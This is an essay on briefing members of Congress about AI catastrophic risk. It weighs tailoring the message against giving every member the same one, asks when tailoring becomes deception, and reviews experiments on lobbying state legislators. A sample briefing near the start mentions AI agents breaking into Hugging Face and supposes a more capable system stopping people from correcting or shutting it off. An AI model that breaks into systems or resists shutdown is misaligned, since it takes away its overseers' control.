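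Labour groups and people worried about AI catastrophe can cooperate even though their concerns differ. Both criticised the draft Great American AI Act for preempting state laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A union may want states to remain free to protect workers, while a safety group may want them to be able to regulate frontier models. Both can ask a member to oppose the same clause, each giving its own reason.

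### One briefing for two members

Suppose an advocate has meetings in early 2027 with two members of the House Education and Workforce Committee. One works on its Workforce Protections subcommittee and cares about layoffs. The other is on the subcommittee for schools. The central part of the briefing would be the same for both:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. They train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they can't yet reliably check what aims a system has acquired. In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face. A much more capable system that did something like this might also stop people from correcting it or switching it off. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and some reject the warning altogether. We think the danger is serious enough for Congress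 to act before anyone builds such a system.

The sentences around it would change:

| Part | Labour member | Education member |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | "You have been asking what AI is doing to jobs. We came about a separate danger from the most capable systems." | "You have been working on how schools should use AI. We came about a separate danger from the most capable systems." |
| Link to the member's work | "Labour law matters here because a company's own employees may be the first to see a dangerous test result." | "Chatbots that give children harmful advice are a much smaller problem, but they also show that developers don't always get the behaviour they want." |
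| Messenger | A former AI company engineer who can explain what it costs to speak up | A teacher from the district, with someone who can answer technical questions |
| Ask | "If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act comes back this year, would you cosponsor it and request a hearing in your subcommittee?" | "If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act comes back this year, would you cosponsor it and vote for it in committee?" |

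The two requests are nearly identical because the bill would go to the full committee, where both members can vote on it. A purely educational request, such as more money for AI literacy, might please the second member more but would do nothing about the danger the advocate has just described. The bill must be reintroduced because Congress did not act on it before the end of 2026, and unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress.

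The evidence for AI risk belongs in the part of the briefing that is the same for every committee, so the advocate doesn't offer the labour committee member hiring figures as proof that AI is slipping out of control. Similarly, the teacher can draw on experience to show the education committee member how students use chatbots, but the teacher's technical colleague has to answer questions about whether anyone could switch off a superintelligence.

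If the labour member says she only has time for jobs, the advocate can instead suggest an addition to the Clarity Act under which AI developers would separately report how much of their own research AI now does. She would learn whether AI is replacing some of the country's best-paid engineers, and people worried about loss of control would learn how quickly companies are automating the work of building more capable systems.

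## The dispute over changing the message for each audience

The two sample briefings differ in their opening, speaker and request, but both members hear the same account of the danger. Some advocates distrust even that much variation. In the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, Torres lists "Change your message per audience" among things not to do, without explanation. Torres probably means that advocates may vary their examples but not their claims, since Torres also tells them to adapt during the last part of the meeting. A strict reading would stop an advocate from mentioning a member's own bill.

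García Martínez wrote in 2025 that ControlAI's view of the problem, its solutions and its request stayed the same for Labour and Conservative parliamentarians. She changed how she described the Labour government's promise to turn voluntary AI commitments into law. She would tell a Labour politician "you have committed" to this and a Conservative that the government had. Few people on either side of the dispute would object to that. The two sides disagree about whether an advocate may choose a different danger for each listener.

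### The case for tailoring

The argument for tailoring has three premises:

1. Legislators and their staff have very little time for any one subject.
2. They spend that time on problems that concern their voters or belong to their committees.
3. An advocate who opens with one of those problems is more likely to get a hearing for an unfamiliar one.

The first premise is hard to dispute, given how many subjects a legislative assistant covers. Research on state legislators gives the second some support. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found in *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians when they choose priorities, and that politically engaged partisans in their states have the most influence.

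Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, and much of the evidence for it comes from the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), recommend that campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. A technology founder who is new to AI safety makes a similar case in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), using a British experiment by the Social Change Lab. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. On an index that set environmental harms at 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14.

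Legislators may respond differently, and the founder agrees. In the essay, the founder praises ControlAI for using the extinction message with British parliamentarians and objects only to using it to build public pressure. The experiment is therefore relevant to Congress mainly through the second premise, that if voters care more about power bills than extinction, their representatives probably will too.

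Tailoring also requires the listener to move from the familiar problem to the unfamiliar one. The founder's precedent is the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the harm that prompted it, but it still regulates online platforms for what they show people. Going from a chatbot that harms teenagers to a ban on superintelligence is a much bigger step, and a legislator could easily stop at regulating chatbots.

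### The case for one message

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Members compare notes, so they may catch an advocate who tells them different things.
2. A softened message wins support for the wrong policy.
3. Candour builds trust.

Some evidence suggests that information spreads between legislators. When the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on bills, their office-mates changed their behaviour too, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Any estimate of how often members of Congress would compare two AI briefings is a guess. They probably never discuss most of their meetings with each other, but a request to ban a technology is unusual enough to come up.

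The second premise depends on how far the substitute concern is from the real one. A deepfake law would do as little to prevent extinction as an AI literacy bill. Misuse of AI to design a pathogen is much closer, because some safety tests and licensing rules could address both that and loss of control.

The case for candour comes largely from Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares says that arguments about issues the speaker thinks are secondary won't quite make sense to listeners, for the same reasons the speaker thinks they are secondary. Listeners will then conclude that the speaker is confused or not being fully honest. Soares has been talking to elected officials since mid-2023 and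 says that discussing superintelligence directly goes over far better than steering them to issues such as deepfakes. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he adds that people notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief accordingly.

MIRI took the same approach in the Senate. In a written statement for a 2023 forum on AI, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend.

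The evidence that candour works better is mostly personal experience. Officials who agree to talk to Soares may be unusually open to his message, and he has no comparison group. García Martínez has better evidence, since one in three of the parliamentarians she briefed publicly supported a campaign that acknowledged extinction risk. People had told her at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. Her result shows they were wrong, but it doesn't show that a milder campaign would have won fewer supporters.

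Some members of Congress also raise loss of control themselves. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, describes a House hearing at which Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. An advocate who avoided the subject with him for fear of sounding strange would have misjudged him.

García Martínez also argues for candour on moral grounds. She writes that legislators deserve the truth, and that an advocate who believes humanity faces an extinction risk helps nobody by concealing that belief. This rules out hiding the belief, but an advocate could still spend the first five minutes of a briefing on something else.

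### How Akash changed his emphasis

Akash took a middle course in his 2023 meetings. He mentioned loss of control, superintelligence and self-improving AI, but did not usually emphasise them. He listed them among other threats, some of which sounded less speculative, such as malicious use and race pressures between developers. As he remembers it, he drew on an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS.

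He says he didn't hide anything, and a list that includes the advocate's main worry is honest. But a staffer who hears about several threats in half an hour will probably remember the most familiar one. If that is misuse, she may favour punishing people who abuse AI systems over restricting how companies build them.

Akash later came to put more emphasis on loss of control. In a 2025 comment on García Martínez's post, he wrote that getting policymakers to understand it matters more than teaching them that AI has big risks, and that they don't have to think about it for most other technologies. García Martínez agreed, because loss of control explains why regulation has to cover the development of AI as well as its use. She had met people who assumed that an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does.

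Akash also now puts more weight on sudden jumps in capability and on AI systems that automate AI research. He thinks policymakers are more open to discussing these subjects than they were in 2023, so his earlier choice may have been reasonable for his audience at the time.

### When tailoring becomes deception

An advocate deceives a member by deliberately giving them a false belief, whether through a false statement or through true statements chosen to hide the real reason for a request. Leaving something out isn't deceptive in itself, because nobody can explain everything in a half-hour briefing.

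An advocate can make the same claims to two members in a different order, starting with chatbots for one and loss of control for the other. This isn't deceptive, because both members get the same information. It can mislead by accident if the advocate spends 25 minutes on chatbots and mentions extinction while leaving. A meeting request like the Millbrook email prevents most of this.

An advocate can make the same claims to two members but ask one to cosponsor a bill and the other to sign a letter. This is honest if the advocate wants both and doesn't present either as the whole plan. ControlAI has described its aims differently in different countries. In Britain, García Martínez proposed an independent regulator and a licensing system, with power to forbid the development of superintelligence. In the United States, ControlAI leads with a global prohibition. The two descriptions differ in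 emphasis but don't contradict each other. It would be deceptive to tell one member that the group supports overriding state AI laws and another that it opposes doing so.

An advocate might talk to a member of the labour committee only about jobs and then ask her to back a ban on superintelligence. Everything the advocate says may be true, since some data do show fewer openings for young workers and superintelligence would threaten many more jobs. But if the advocate's real reason for the ban is the risk of extinction, the member leaves with a false belief about why the advocate's group wants it. She might offer to trade the ban for a retraining programme, or defend it to a reporter without knowing what its main supporters think. This is deception, because the advocate knows the missing reason would matter to her and withholds it to get her support.

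The same speech could be honest from a union official who wants to ban superintelligence because of jobs, since it would give the member the official's real reason. Lobbyists routinely pick whichever true argument will appeal to a legislator. Although members expect this, they also usually know what the lobbyist wants. A member can guess that a dairy association wants higher dairy incomes, but she can't guess that a group talking about entry-level jobs is mainly worried about human extinction. The advocate could fix the problem by adding one sentence: "Our main reason for wanting this ban is that people might lose control of such a system."

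Two members may discover that an advocate gave them different accounts. This doesn't prove that the advocate deceived anyone. If one heard how whistleblower law relates to loss of control and the other heard how chatbots relate to it, they can combine the accounts and learn more. But suppose the advocate told a Republican that the main danger is China building superintelligence first, and told a Democrat that it is American companies building it at all. The advocate can believe both are dangerous, but can't honestly call each the main danger. At least one member already had a false belief about the advocate's position before the two spoke, and afterward neither will trust the advocate's next claim.

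An advocate can check for this kind of deception by asking whether they would be comfortable sending each member the notes from both meetings. The briefings for the labour and education members would pass this check.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Other critics object to the extinction message even when everyone hears the same version. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others think it distracts from present harms, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. Critics also say it helps AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful.

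The best evidence against the first complaint comes from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. The message could still take legislators' time away from immediate harms, because a committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on facial recognition. Advocates who say that legislators have too little time for AI can't easily deny this.

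When a staffer mentions more immediate problems, Torres suggests answering that companies expect human-level AI within two or three years, that it would affect every other problem, and that legal frameworks take years to negotiate. This is an argument that the trade is worth making, but it relies on the companies' own forecasts, which is awkward if the staffer then objects that those companies exaggerate.

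The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* suggests answering that objection by saying that a company seeking investment would play down the dangers, because extinction risk isn't a sales pitch. This answer isn't obviously right, because investors can also take a warning that a product could overpower humanity as a sign that it will be extremely capable, and a large company may welcome safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

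David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a better answer, recorded on openparliament.ca. He said the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. His reply works even if the staffer distrusts every company in the industry. It shows that the companies did not invent the worry, though the worry could still be mistaken.

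People on the two sides can also campaign together without agreeing on which danger comes first. In February 2026 PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, marched in London with Pull the Plug, which focuses on existing harms. Around 300 people took part, with equal numbers from each group, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

### Trials of tailored emails

The best experimental evidence on tailoring comes from emails to state legislators about subjects other than AI. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested whether legislators would pay more attention to research on child abuse and other harmful childhood experiences if it covered their own state and its budget. Purtle, a public health researcher, sent two emails in March and April 2021, the first of which reached 6,509 legislators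 in all 50 states.

The emails came in three versions, each with a different subject line, text and one-page policy brief. One had national figures on how common the problem was, and another had figures for the legislator's own state. The third had the state figures plus an estimate of what child maltreatment cost the state's child welfare, special education and criminal justice systems.

| Version | Opened first email | Opened second email | Clicked through to brief, first email | Clicked through to brief, second email |
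|---|---|---|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| State figures | 14.9% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 20.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

Legislators were more likely to open the emails about costs, but no more likely to open the brief. Few legislators in any group asked the researchers for advice. Only 16 did so after the first email and 22 after the second. Local figures without costs did not reliably help, and in the first email they did worse than national figures.

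The parties also responded differently. In the first email, 28.4 percent of Democrats opened the version with costs and 19.3 percent opened the national version. Among Republicans, the rates were 17.4 and 17.8 percent, and only 11.3 percent opened the version with state figures alone. In earlier surveys, Republican legislators had valued economic evidence about such issues more than Democrats had. An advocate who relied on those surveys would have sent Republicans the version with costs, which they opened no more often than the national version.

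The number of emails makes these differences look more certain than they are. The researchers assigned whole states to each version, because colleagues in the same legislature might share what they received. If several states where legislators read a lot of email happened to get the version with costs, that version would look better regardless of its content. Once Purtle and colleagues accounted for such variation between states, the version sent no longer had a statistically significant effect on opening rates. With only 50 states, that method could have detected only a very large effect.

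Tailored material can also change what readers conclude. In a 2021 survey experiment, 133 state legislators and staffers read a brief on the same subject with either state or national data. Among Democrats, 52.2 percent of those who read the state version said parents were "very much to blame" for the consequences, compared with 26.1 percent of those who read the national one, according to *Unintended consequences of disseminating behavioral health evidence* (2023). The effect among Republicans was not significant. The sample was small, but the result is a reason for caution when adding local details to a briefing. A member who hears about layoffs in her district might blame the local employer and lose interest in how developers build AI systems.

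A trial of messages about AI found little difference between emphasising technological competition and emphasising ethics. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email used one of these two frames and contained a story, expert information or just the organisation's background. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers counted clicks on further material and on a webinar registration link, as well as webinar attendance.

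Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Legislators engaged equally with the ethical and economic frames. Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this held regardless of party. That suggests an advocate has less to gain from matching the frame to a legislator's politics than many people assume. However, the trial ran a year before ChatGPT came out, and none of its frames was about human extinction.

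The closest test of fitting material to a committee involved state legislators on health committees. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* describes a programme that sent them up to 75 emails over 13 months during the pandemic, each summarising research and explaining why it was relevant at that moment. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, there were 3,034 legislators in the programme and 1,016 in a control group. Those in the programme produced 24 percent more social media posts containing research language than those in the control group. The comparison can't show whether the emails worked because they fitted the committees' concerns or because there were so many of them.

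### What an opened email shows

Purtle's team recorded an email as opened when a mail program downloaded an invisible one-pixel image from the top of the message. The team couldn't tell from this whether the legislator or a staffer opened it, or whether anyone read past the first line. Some mail programs block such images, so the count misses some readers. Others now download them automatically, so the same method would count as opened some messages that nobody has read.

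The higher opening rate in Purtle's trial is probably due to the words "economic impact" in the subject line, since recipients could see the cost estimates only after opening the email. This is a reason for someone requesting a meeting about AI to write the subject line carefully, but not a reason to build the whole briefing around a committee's budget.

Clicking a link takes slightly more effort but is still far from support. In a small pilot in Canada's Northwest Territories, researchers emailed 20 policymakers a link to a public pledge, and some of the emails included personal stories or a checklist. According to *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, 35 percent clicked the link and nobody signed the pledge.

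None of these trials compared a briefing that opened with a committee's own concern with one that opened with extinction risk. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to assign the two openings at random, keep the claims and the request the same, and compare how many members in each group later cosponsored a bill.

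## Experiments on whether informing legislators changes what they do

The choice of opening matters only if a briefing can change what a member does afterwards. Researchers have tested this with randomised experiments, mostly in state legislatures and on subjects such as veterans' benefits and student aid. They choose at random which legislators receive the information, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and a large difference in their later behaviour is probably due to the information. Their results conflict, partly because they tested quite different things.

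### Three ways a briefing could work

A briefing could change a member's mind, and should do so most easily when the member has no settled view. An off-committee member who has heard little about AI should therefore be easier to persuade than a long-serving member of Energy and Commerce. But members know that advocates have reasons to exaggerate. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, add that members already get information from committee reports, party leaders, colleagues and voters, so they may learn little from one more source that affects a yes-or-no vote. If lobbying worked mainly by persuasion, lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators, but they spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them.

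Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works as a legislative subsidy. Influencing a bill takes work, and a member's office has little time to divide among several issues. An advocate who supplies research, political intelligence and draft text helps the member do more towards a goal she already has. If an office gives six hours a month to AI and outside help doubles its productivity, it gets twelve hours' worth of work done. An office that gives no time to AI gains nothing, because it has no work to make more productive.

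The help could lead an office already considering work on AI to start it, but this theory predicts that most off-committee members will not change what they do after a briefing. The rare off-committee member who already worries about AI might benefit more than a committee chair, who has expert staff to do the same work.

A briefing could also shift attention without changing anyone's opinion. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that an issue gets a brief opportunity, which he called a policy window, when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and the politics favour action, all at once. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that legislatures neglect most issues for years and then change policy in bursts, often after people start to see an issue differently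 or a new committee takes it up. On this view, briefing a member whose committees do not handle AI might achieve nothing for a year and then matter a great deal in the week after an accident, because her staff remember whom to call. An experiment that ends after six months would probably miss this effect.

If briefings work by persuasion, they should mostly affect members who were undecided. If they work as a subsidy, they should mostly affect existing supporters. If they work by drawing attention, their timing should matter more than who receives them.

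### From an opened email to a law

Researchers can count several things after a briefing. From the weakest sign of change to the strongest, they are:

1. Someone in the office opens an email or clicks a link.
2. A staffer tells a survey that the issue, or research on it, is important.
3. The member says something in public, such as a social media post or a signature on a statement.
4. The member cosponsors a bill.
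5. The member introduces a bill, or changes what one of her bills would do.
6. The member votes differently from how she would otherwise have voted.
7. Congress passes a law that it would not otherwise have passed.

The order is only approximate. Researchers learn less from a vote on a bill that everyone supports than from a cosponsorship, and some public statements take more courage than either. For example, a member who says that AI could cause human extinction risks more than one who cosponsors a bill to fund research.

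Whether briefings change the legislative agenda is much harder to test than whether they change individual members, because briefed and unbriefed members sit in the same chamber, which either passes a bill or doesn't. If researchers briefed a random half of the House, they could learn whether those members cosponsored more bills than the rest, but not whether the House spent more time on AI as a result, because they would have no second House to compare it with.

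### Briefings on veterans' bills

The most encouraging experiment for advocates took place in a part-time state legislature in the South. A staffer for the Veterans Caucus briefed 76 members of the lower house one-on-one about veterans' bills (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). Zelizer later told the Niskanen Center that he had held these meetings himself.

The study randomly assigned each legislator four of 16 bills to hear about. For each bill, the staffer explained what problem it addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law, and left a printed report that named its sponsors. He made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All 76 legislators agreed to meet, though one ended up taking the briefing by phone and another sent an assistant. By comparison, only about half of the congressional offices in the access experiment offered a meeting.

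Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had heard about and 8.1 percent of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators reduced the estimate to 5.0 points (1.6 to 8.4). The 304 pairings of a legislator with a bill covered in a briefing produced 41 cosponsorships, compared with about 25 expected without the briefings. The 76 meetings therefore yielded about 16 extra cosponsorships, or about one for every five meetings.

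The briefings worked mainly on legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Cosponsorship rose from 5.1 to 10.7 percent among legislators with an average record of doing so, and hardly changed among those who rarely did. The subsidy theory predicts this pattern, although Zelizer warns that he could not randomise how much legislators had in common.

One bill, however, contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor later corrected. Legislators who had heard about that bill were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and about 17 points less likely to vote for it. Merely giving supporters free help would not reduce their support, so this result looks like persuasion. The evidence is weak because Zelizer singled out the bill after the experiment and the fall in cosponsorship could easily be due to chance.

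He also checked whether the briefings had merely told legislators that the bills existed. Every legislator should already have known about the bills that reached the floor, but the briefings raised cosponsorship of those bills by 5.8 points, about as much as for the other bills. The legislators therefore probably learned something about the bills beyond the fact that they existed.

This experiment is unusually relevant to off-committee members because the legislature had no veterans committee. A few years earlier, it had abolished the joint committee that covered the subject. After that, the median House member's rate of cosponsoring veterans' bills fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans either. Nearly everyone Zelizer briefed therefore lacked an obvious source of advice on veterans' issues, and a good briefing could provide that advice.

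An off-committee member of Congress has more sources of advice on AI, including colleagues such as Jay Obernolte, policy staff and the Congressional Research Service. The veterans' bills were also cheap and popular. One probably failed because it would have cost the state about $200,000 a year, whereas a licensing system for AI developers would affect some of the world's richest companies. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would move a senator on a prominent issue like the Affordable Care Act.

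Cosponsorship was a sensible main outcome because only six of the 16 bills reached the floor, and only the flawed one drew any votes against it. Zelizer quotes the former senator Richard Lugar, who thought legislators considered cosponsorships more carefully than votes. Lugar's centre ranks members of Congress by how often they cosponsor across party lines, so he had some stake in that view.

Zelizer (2019) argues in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that legislators follow their colleagues' positions. If so, an experiment can underestimate the effect of briefings, because some legislators in the comparison group will have learned from a briefed colleague. This spread may be weaker in Congress, where members don't share offices.

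### The same kind of information from lobbyists

A year later, researchers ran another experiment in the same southern legislature with a different messenger. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports this experiment and three more from a northern state with a full-time, well-staffed legislature. The three lobbyists who took part all had existing relationships in their legislature.

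The southern lobbyist was a volunteer, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators randomly assigned to him and told each about four of 16 veterans' bills. In the north, a private college's lobbyist sent out one-page research sheets on student aid and building grants in 2016 and 2017, and the president of a colleges' association emailed legislators about student aid in 2018.

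The northern programmes were items in the state budget, which legislators don't cosponsor, so the researchers counted supportive posts on Twitter instead. The 95 percent intervals below follow from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Legislators | Outcome | Support without the information | Support with it | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
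| South, 2016, meetings | 81 | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| North, 2016, emails | 210 | Posts | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| North, 2017, emails and letters | 206 | Posts | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| North, 2018, emails | 196 | Posts | 0% | 0% | 0 |

No lobbyist had a detectable effect. The southern experiment is the most informative because it involved face-to-face meetings and a serious outcome. Its interval excludes an effect as large as the 5 points found in Zelizer's earlier experiment, but a rise of 1 or 2 points remains possible.

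The northern experiments provide less evidence about briefings. In the first two, the lobbyist asked every legislator to post in support of both programmes and sent each one a research sheet about only one of them. Because every legislator heard from the lobbyist, these experiments tested only whether adding the sheet helped. Very few legislators posted anything. The percentages for 2016 correspond to six posts without the sheet and three with it. In 2018 the researchers did not contact the comparison group, but nobody in either group posted, so that experiment could hardly have detected any effect.

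The southern experiment also gave some legislators the same information through a staffer for the Veterans Caucus. Legislators supported 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer had explained to them, compared with 16.3 percent of bills in the comparison group. Camp and colleagues say in their abstract that the staffer's information was influential, and they conclude that legislators are more cautious about lobbyists.

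But the staffer had, by chance, explained two unusually popular bills more often than the others. Once the researchers adjusted for this, his estimated effect shrank to 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10, so this isn't clear evidence of any effect. The gap of about 5 points between the staffer and the volunteer could also be due to chance.

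The positive result is more convincing when combined with Zelizer's earlier one. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of nearly 5 points for a caucus staffer's briefing, with an interval from about 2 to 8. So there is decent evidence that briefings from a trusted insider work in this one legislature, but much less evidence that they work better than briefings from outsiders.

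Other trials that Camp and colleagues describe also suggest that expertise alone does little. In a 2022 study by Grose and others, legislators were 12 points more likely to publicly support an education budget item when a lobbyist took their staffer to dinner to discuss it, but meetings in the capitol building had no such effect. Congress's gift rules generally prevent AI advocates from buying staffers dinner if their organisation has registered lobbyists.

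Another explanation from Camp and colleagues is that the lobbyists arrived late, when the bills already existed and, in the north, were heading for the floor. Outside experts may have more influence while an office is still deciding what to draft. Camp and colleagues also point out that legislators hear from parties, donors, voters, journalists and lobbyists about the same decision. These influences can't all have large, independent effects, so most attempts to influence a legislator must fail.

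Most people who ask Congress for meetings about AI risk resemble the southern volunteer more than the caucus staffer. They may know the subject well, but they are outsiders who want something. The nearest equivalents to the staffer are the fellows who work in congressional offices and the aides who help run the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. An advocate who persuades that caucus to circulate a neutral summary of several AI bills would be copying the approach with the best evidence behind it, but the summary would have to be neutral even about bills the advocate likes.

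### The trial in Congress

The main experiment on informing Congress concerned children and families. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to either the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme or a comparison group that got publicly available research materials.

Programme staff first ask an office what it is working on and what it needs to know. They then match the office with a team of researchers trained for the task, arrange a meeting, and help the researchers answer the office's requests. The office might ask for a fact sheet, a speaker for an event or comments on a draft bill. Nobody lobbies for a particular policy. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that an earlier pilot with ten offices produced 79 requests for evidence.

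In the six months after the programme began in 2019, the offices in the trial introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions. Of these, 405 were about children and families, and 108 of those contained language about research, such as a statistic, a reference to a study or a call for a new one. Crowley and colleagues found that 23 percent more offices in the programme introduced at least one bill with such language, and 21 percent fewer introduced one without it. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* calls the 23 percent difference statistically significant.

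Staff in the programme also rated research 7 percent higher than other staff did for understanding problems, but no higher for designing a policy or winning an argument.

The two groups did not differ in whether they introduced any bills about children and families. This is only weak evidence against the idea that briefings shift attention, because 92 percent of the offices introduced at least one such bill during the trial, so the programme had almost no room to increase that share. Crowley and colleagues also say that they were trying to change how members wrote laws rather than how many they wrote.

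The trial is good evidence that outsiders can affect the text of bills, which is a stronger outcome than a click or a post. It is weaker evidence about whether the bills improved. A bill that asks for a study counts as using research even if its other provisions are mistaken, and legislators can add a statistic to a bill without changing what it would do.

For AI, the result is most encouraging for groups that offer to help offices with their existing projects. An office that wants to write a bill about AI in schools might well accept a researcher's help and write a better-informed bill. The trial doesn't show that a group can persuade an office to take up loss of control, because the programme followed the offices' own priorities. Most off-committee members also have no AI bill for a researcher to improve, whereas nearly every office in the trial was already writing bills on the trial's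 subject.

### How large an effect 100 offices can reveal

Trials in Congress are small because there are few offices to study. Suppose researchers randomly choose 50 offices for an AI briefing, don't brief another 50, and count how many in each group cosponsor a particular bill. Suppose also that 10 percent, or five of every 50 offices, would cosponsor it without a briefing, a little above the rate in Zelizer's first experiment.

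The difference between the groups will vary by chance. The standard error measures how much:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₂(1 − p₂)/50)

Here p₁ is the share of offices that cosponsor without a briefing and p₂ is the share that cosponsor after one. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Meeting both standards requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first plus 0.84 for the second).

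The smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect is a rise in cosponsorship from five offices in 50 to 16, or from 10 to 32 percent. At 32 percent, the standard error is 0.078, and 2.8 times that is 22 percentage points, which matches the difference. If briefings doubled cosponsorship to 20 percent, the standard error would be √(0.0018 + 0.0032), or 0.071, and the trial would need a difference of 2.8 × 0.071, or about 20 points. The real difference would be only 10 points, so the trial would probably miss it.

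Larger trials do better, but slowly:

| Offices in the trial | Smallest reliably detectable rise from 10 percent |
|---|---|
| 100 | To 32 percent |
| 200 | To 25 percent |
| 535 (every member of Congress) | To 18 percent |
| About 1,360 | To 15 percent |

Detecting an effect the size of Zelizer's would therefore require more than twice as many members as Congress has. Refusals would make detection even harder. If only half of the 50 chosen offices accept a briefing, the briefing has to raise cosponsorship by 44 points among those that accept to raise it by 22 points across all 50.

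The published percentages from the congressional trial fit 92 offices, which suggests that four of the 96 dropped out of the analysis. Across both groups, about 65 percent of offices introduced a bill on children and families that contained research language. With 46 offices in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 10 percentage points, so only a difference of roughly 20 points or more would be statistically significant.

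The reported 23 percent is probably a difference in percentage points, such as 77 percent of offices compared with 54 percent. If it meant that one share was 23 percent larger than the other, the shares would be about 72 and 58 percent, a gap too small for a simple test to distinguish from chance. On either reading, the true effect may be smaller than the estimate, because a trial of this size produces a significant result only when the estimate is very large, and an estimate that large is often partly due to chance.

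Zelizer detected a much smaller effect with only 76 legislators because he had 16 bills. Each legislator heard about some bills and not others, which gave him 1,216 pairings of legislator and bill and let him compare how the same legislator treated the two groups of bills. Researchers could try the same with AI by briefing every office on a few bills chosen at random from a dozen. This works only if learning about one bill doesn't change a member's view of the rest. A briefing on scholarships for military cadets is unlikely to affect anyone's opinion of a tax break for disabled veterans. But a member who learns why developers might lose control of an AI system could reasonably become more favourable to both a licensing bill and a whistleblower bill.

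### Hearing from voters

Contact from voters has had clearer effects on legislators' votes than expert information has. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Bergan studied an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. State legislators randomly chosen to receive the emails were substantially more likely to vote for the bill. Bergan and Richard Cole ran a second trial in Michigan, in which constituents contacted randomly chosen legislators about a bill. *Call Your Legislator* reports that this contact had an effect of about 12 percentage points on voting.

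Not every such trial has found a clear effect. Camp and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's staff did not help the group's bill, and there was only some evidence that calls from constituents helped.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested a different kind of information, constituents' opinions, in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a tax rebate plan that the legislature was about to consider. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the 70 state representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives voted more in line with local opinion than the others did. With 35 legislators in each group, the experiment could detect only a large effect, so its estimate may be too high for the same reason as the estimate from Congress.

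*Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee, 2020), a review for campaigners, concludes from research like this that grassroots lobbying works and that a small number of people can make a big difference. That is a reasonable conclusion for minor bills in state legislatures, where ten emails may be more than a legislator usually gets. A member of Congress represents about 760,000 people and hears from organised campaigns all the time, so ten emails about AI would probably have much less effect.

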